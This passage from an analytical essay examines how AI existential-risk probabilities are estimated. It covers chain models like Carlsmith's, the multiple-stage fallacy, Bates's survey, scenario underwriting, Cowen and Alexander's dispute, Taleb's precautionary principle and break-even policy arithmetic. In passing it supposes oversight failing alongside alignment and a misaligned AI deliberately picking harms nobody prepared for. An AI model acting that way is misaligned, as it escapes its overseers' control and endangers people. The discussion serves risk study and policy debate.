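In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

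The entry *multiple stage fallacy* on the forum LessWrong uses this case to explain why long chains tend to produce totals that are too low. People underestimate how much they would learn from seeing the early stages succeed. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so likely to win the fifth. People also avoid assigning probabilities near 100%, so every added stage lowers the total. And they treat stages as necessary when they can be bypassed. Silver had listed a contested convention as the sixth stage, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates.

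Taleb's coin shows how large the first of these errors can be. Suppose a coin has a 1% chance of having two heads and a 99% chance of being fair. The chance of heads on each throw is 50.5%, and multiplying that by itself 20 times gives about one in 860,000. The true chance of 20 heads is just over 1%, because a long run of heads makes it nearly certain that the coin has two heads and will keep landing heads.

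Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. Silver's forecast is weak support for that conclusion, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen and, according to the entry itself, a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. The gap between his 25% and the markets' 75% is better evidence against Silver, though markets can also be wrong. The errors are in how people choose the numbers, and a forecaster who conditions properly can avoid them.

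The complaint applies to the four-safeguard model as well as to Carlsmith's, because both multiply the probabilities of several steps. If alignment fails because powerful AI is hard to understand, oversight will probably fail for the same reason, so 50% is too low a probability for its failure. Grossi's drop to 0.39% also comes from adding stages at 50% each. But adding items can also inflate the total when they are separate routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one disaster, and someone who wants a higher figure can keep adding routes.

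### Uncertainty about each step

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) argues that chain models overstate the risk because they use a single number for each step. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence and to give probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for every step. About half of them were below 3%. The geometric mean of all 5,000, an average that very low values pull down sharply, was 1.6%.

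A smaller example shows what happened. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The four possible combinations give overall probabilities of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is only 9%, because one low figure is enough to make the result low.

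As with a bet, expected loss depends on the mean. In Bates's data, the ordinary averages of the 42 people's answers multiply to about 9.7%, which is also the average of the 5,000 forecasts. The 18.7% is higher because Bates averaged the answers to each step in a different way. Anyone who trusts the survey at all should therefore start from roughly 10%, not 1.6%, when deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

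Bates has a better case for looking at the whole spread of forecasts. If research could establish whether the risk is very low or very high, the right policy would differ greatly between the two, and neither would resemble the policy for a middling risk. It's less clear that the spread in the survey reflects such a difference, because it records disagreement among 42 people, and a forecast assembled from six of their answers may not match what any of them believes.

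The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, and Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the two-step example, if both steps are always high together or low together, the total is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Links between steps, which are the concern of the multiple-stage fallacy, can therefore change even the mean.

Bates varied the probabilities thoroughly but barely changed the model. A search for other quantified models found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. Bates therefore makes a milder form of Dr. John's mistake, doubting the odds at every step but taking the list of steps as given. Bates acknowledges this gap and recommends more work on it.

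### The case for explicit steps

Carlsmith makes the modest claim that his numbers communicate his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for others to disagree productively. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also argue that their model requires optimists to say which safeguard they expect to work and why.

The criticism of both models supports this defence. Grossi could dispute the 50% for oversight, and Dung could name a missing safeguard, only because the steps were written out. Similarly, in Bates's survey, the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts had a total of 29.6%, against 18.7% for the whole group. The largest part of the gap came from one step, whether a misbehaving AI would gain enough power to disempower humanity, which the experts put at 75.9% and the whole group at 57.0%. Asking only for p(doom) would have revealed the disagreement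 but not which steps it came from.

A total that is easy to criticise can still be inaccurate, however. Carlsmith notes that very exact definitions can exclude scenarios that ought to count. More precise definitions can therefore make a model's steps easier to test while making the model cover less of what people fear.

### Harms nobody has listed

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to deal with omissions directly. They argue that AI poses a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty, because nobody can list all the events that need probabilities. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known only to God. They propose to keep moving events from the third group into the second.

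One team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would combine the results, publish them and commission the next story. Keeping the two jobs separate would let the underwriters give a frightening but implausible story a probability near zero. The proposal is based on a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

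In the mathematical version, a catastrophe of a given type happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, so the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices only a share π of the risk and underestimates the loss by (1 − π)λξ. In a made-up example, a $50 billion catastrophe happens once a century on average and the analyst notices a fifth of the risk, so the estimate is $400 million a year too low.

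The procedure might well have helped Taleb's casino foresee the tiger attack, but it only partly avoids the ludic objection. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some catastrophes will remain unimagined, and they have no way to measure how many. They also note that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose a harm that people had not prepared for. A longer list would then shift some of the danger to harms not on the list instead of revealing it.

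In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly had to estimate what the bomb would cost, which they could work out from buildings, wages and medical expenses. Underwriters pricing an AI takeover would also have to estimate how often to expect one, and they would face the same reference class problem as anyone else who estimates p(doom).

The scenarios may be more useful than the numbers attached to them. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. Given this scenario, a government can watch for suspicious requests to AI systems and check laboratories for the ingredients without first agreeing on how likely the attack is.

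## Deciding when the odds are unknown

Slowing down AI research would cost far more than checking laboratories for nerve-agent ingredients. But even if nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe, as opponents of a slowdown often argue, it doesn't follow that going ahead is safe.

### From "unknown" to "small"

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues for going ahead with AI. He writes that most Americans alive today have known neither a serious challenge to American power nor radical technological change, so AI will catch them unprepared. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era foresaw where it would lead, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely.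 He also distrusts long arguments about doom, because he thinks destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that holds together, so people who reason about the future from scratch tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

Cowen supports research on AI alignment and has funded some of it. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that Americans cannot stay put, because the calm period is ending whatever they do about AI, so they should at least get something in return, such as help with other existential risks and a longer lead over China.

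Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to infer that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will turn out fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what the aliens wanted.

Alexander considers three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument and finds none convincing. The first is that inventions have a good safety record, since none of the hundred or so major ones has killed humanity. But someone could equally count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded its predecessor and, by Alexander's account, wiped it out. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, thinking up more things the aliens might want would make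 the starship safer. The third is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it, which is how Alexander remembers doctors responding to the possibility that the new coronavirus spread between people.

The version with a hundred possibilities seems closest to what Cowen wrote, but it also overlooks that more than one possibility could end in extinction. If 30 of a hundred equally likely scenarios end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 30%, even though each scenario has only a 1% chance.

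Alexander's own rule is not much better. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This is the principle of indifference again, and its answer depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, as Grossi showed with the four safeguards. Alexander's 33% estimate for extinction from AI comes from thinking about the subject, not from the rule.

His reply also leaves out Cowen's point that the calm period is ending anyway, which is the stronger part of Cowen's case because it doesn't require the risk to be small. But even if change is unavoidable, a country can still choose how fast to move and what precautions to take. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* makes this argument, accepting that the change is under way and calling for reliable control over what may be the most powerful weapon ever made. A commenter on *Response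 to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* adds that long-term effects are harder to predict than immediate failures. Engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

Doubt about a model should move a forecast towards what the forecaster would believe without it. Suppose a pessimist's model gives a 90% chance of doom and an optimist's gives 1%. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that their model is useless, in which case they would say 50%. The pessimist's estimate falls to 82%, and the optimist's rises to 10.8%. If both would say 1% without a model, the pessimist's estimate falls to 72% and the optimist's stays at 1%. A reader of Richard Ngo's essay *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* points out that doubt is therefore reassuring only to people who have a separate reason to think the danger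 is small.

### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that if an action might severely harm health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. The burden of proof falls on the people proposing the action. Because such a broad rule could block almost anything, the paper limits it to harm that spreads through a whole system and ends in ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses his entire fortune and cannot keep playing.

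One reason to treat ruin differently is that small risks add up. If each trial carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 0.1% chance of ruin per trial adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 trials. Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined, and that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. But eventual ruin is certain only if the risk per trial doesn't shrink quickly. If it started at 0.1% and halved each time, the total would never exceed 0.2%. The calculation doesn't show whether companies that release one powerful AI after another are learning to make them safer or whether each system is more dangerous than the last.

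Their other reason is that ruin is permanent. They add up the harm over all future time, which makes it infinite, so even a tiny probability of ruin outweighs any finite benefit. But suppose a ban on AI also left a slight chance of extinction, perhaps from a pandemic that AI could have stopped. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and the calculation could not rank them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning of this kind to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes any probability of God's existence a sufficient reason to believe. Someone who wants above all to avoid ruin should pick the option with the lowest total chance of it, which still requires comparing probabilities.

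Taleb and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that distrust of models calls for more caution. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and ruin lies three standard deviations below the average, so its chance is 0.13%. If the true standard deviation is twice what the model assumes, ruin is only 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and its chance rises to 6.7%. They apply this argument to climate change, where people who doubt the models often want less action. But for someone who already thinks ruin is more likely than not, a wider spread makes survival more likely, so the argument reverses.

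Taleb and his coauthors apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops because these crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, and because almost everyone eats them. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because an accident stays local and researchers have studied the risks extensively, but large-scale nuclear power could fall under the principle. They also exclude vaccines, and antibiotics if their use stays limited.

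Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, objects that the case against modified crops ignores biology. Taleb and colleagues answer such critics by saying that nobody asks a probabilist studying roulette whether he is a carpenter. This is a strange comparison for Taleb to make, because a probabilist can ignore how the wheel was built only because the odds of roulette are known, and Taleb says this is rarely true outside a casino. Whether a modified gene could endanger the world's food supply depends on rules that biologists are still working out but understand better than a probabilist does.

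### Taleb on AI

The 2014 paper does not discuss AI, but Joseph Walker asked Taleb about it in a podcast interview from about 2024, *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*. Taleb said he had problems with discussing AI in terms of precaution. He saw no immediate reason to think that AI would reproduce itself, and said that a robot could not climb stairs and that people could always shut down their computers. Walker replied that most people who worry about AI do not regard robotics as the obstacle, and asked about an AI that could improve itself by automating AI research. Taleb answered that if this happened, it would be time to worry and to impose constraints, but that nobody can constrain research ahead of time.

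This fits his position on crops, where he opposes releasing modified organisms into nature but not studying them. It is harder to reconcile with the 2014 paper's warning that evidence of ruin comes too late. Waiting for a sign could work if somebody was watching for it and self-improvement left enough time to react, but Taleb gives no reason to expect either. His line between research and use is also hard to draw for an AI that automated research, because it would do so inside a laboratory.

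His answer illustrates a common objection to the precautionary principle. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, doubts that the principle can guide decisions about AI. Most versions apply only when the scientific evidence of danger passes some threshold, and experts disagree too much about AI to say whether the evidence passes it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also calls the principle incoherent, because it counts the harm a technology might do but not the harm of restricting it. The principle needs a threshold, because otherwise it would forbid anything that someone could imagine causing extinction. But to apply the threshold, somebody has to judge how plausible that outcome is, and that judgement is a rough probability.

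Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by looking first at the kind of harm. Nobody has to estimate the chance that the Loch Ness monster exists, because it could not hurt anyone beyond the lake. Crossing the road is dangerous, but one pedestrian's death does not spread to others. This approach works well for local dangers and needs no numbers. An AI takeover, however, would be global and probably permanent, so the dispute is about whether it is plausible. Taleb judges it improbable when he calls fears of a robot takeover "a stretch of the imagination". He and his colleagues make a similar judgement about the worry that scratching one's nose might, through the butterfly effect, end life on Earth. They answer that nature has survived trillions of small disturbances, which amounts to estimating a probability from a track record.

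### Policies that work across a range of estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit many estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and they want governments to make policymaking more responsive to new evidence.

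One reader of the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. The reader argued that policies should also do good if the risk is high, and that someone who thinks the risk is unknowable has little basis for saying that restrictions would increase it.

A break-even calculation shows how much a decision depends on p(doom). Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes a certain measure, L the loss from the catastrophe, and C the cost of the measure after subtracting any other benefits. If the measure cuts the risk by a tenth, it prevents an expected loss of pL/10. It is worth taking if this exceeds C, or in other words if

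p > 10C/L

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $1,000 trillion. A measure that costs $1 billion breaks even at a p(doom) of 0.001%, so even an estimate of 0.01% would justify it. A measure that costs $20 trillion breaks even at 20%, well above both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% in the 2022 tournament. At a cost of $1 trillion, the break-even point is 1%, so superforecasters should reject the measure and the experts should accept it. The decision is therefore the same across the range of 0.38% to 3% for the $1 billion and $20 trillion measures, but not for the $1 trillion one. If the range also includes Yudkowsky's 95%, the $20 trillion measure is open to dispute as well.

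A policy that would pay for itself even if it didn't reduce the risk has a C of zero or less, so it passes at any p. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, but their strict test would rule out a $1 billion measure with no other benefits, even if nearly everyone's p(doom) was high enough to justify it. An infinite L, by contrast, lowers the break-even point to zero for every measure that reduces the risk at all.

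The assumption that the $1 billion measure cuts the risk by a tenth is as hard to check as p itself. If it cuts the risk by only a thousandth, its break-even point rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. If restrictions on AI increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no p(doom) is high enough to justify them on these grounds. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore disagree completely about policy. Another reader of their essay made the related point that policymakers need to know what a measure would change, and p(doom) is not an estimate of that.

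### Talking about the risk

Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that stating a high p(doom) often prevents a useful conversation. He imagines someone who gives a 90% chance of catastrophe after thinking hard and finding hardly any plausible way to survive. A listener objects that nobody can forecast the future well enough to be so sure, and both get frustrated without discussing AI. Ngo thinks this happens because the speaker reports what their own model implies, while the listener expects people to allow for flaws in their models that they cannot identify. He calls this allowance Knightian uncertainty.

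With such listeners, he recommends discussing the model before making claims about the world. If someone says they see few plausible paths to survival, listeners can ask about those paths instead of arguing about whether anybody could know that everyone will die. Claims about the world should be loose enough to hold whether one assumes more or less Knightian uncertainty, and anyone who gives a number should explain that it depends on how much of this uncertainty they allow for. A commenter suggests also naming the circumstances in which the model would fail.

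Ngo believes that disagreements about Knightian uncertainty seldom affect what people should do. That seems right for cheap measures but not for expensive ones, since lowering an estimate from 90% to 10% would reverse the decision on the $20 trillion measure. Another commenter doubts that better wording would resolve the dispute with Cowen, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about how to reason about new technology.

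The host of Doom Debates, a show about the danger from AI, asks guests for their p(doom). One critic objects that the number can hide what a person expects others to do. Some people give a low figure because they are confident that humanity will slow AI development in time, and listeners may take that figure as a reason not to slow it. The host concedes that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone's figure lay between 10% and 90%, but says that more than a third of the guests do not accept that range.

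When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on the show, Tegmark put p(doom) above 90% and Ball put it below 0.1%. The host thinks this gap explains most of their disagreement about policy. With the illustrative loss of $1,000 trillion, cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth more than $90 trillion on Tegmark's estimate and less than $100 billion on Ball's.
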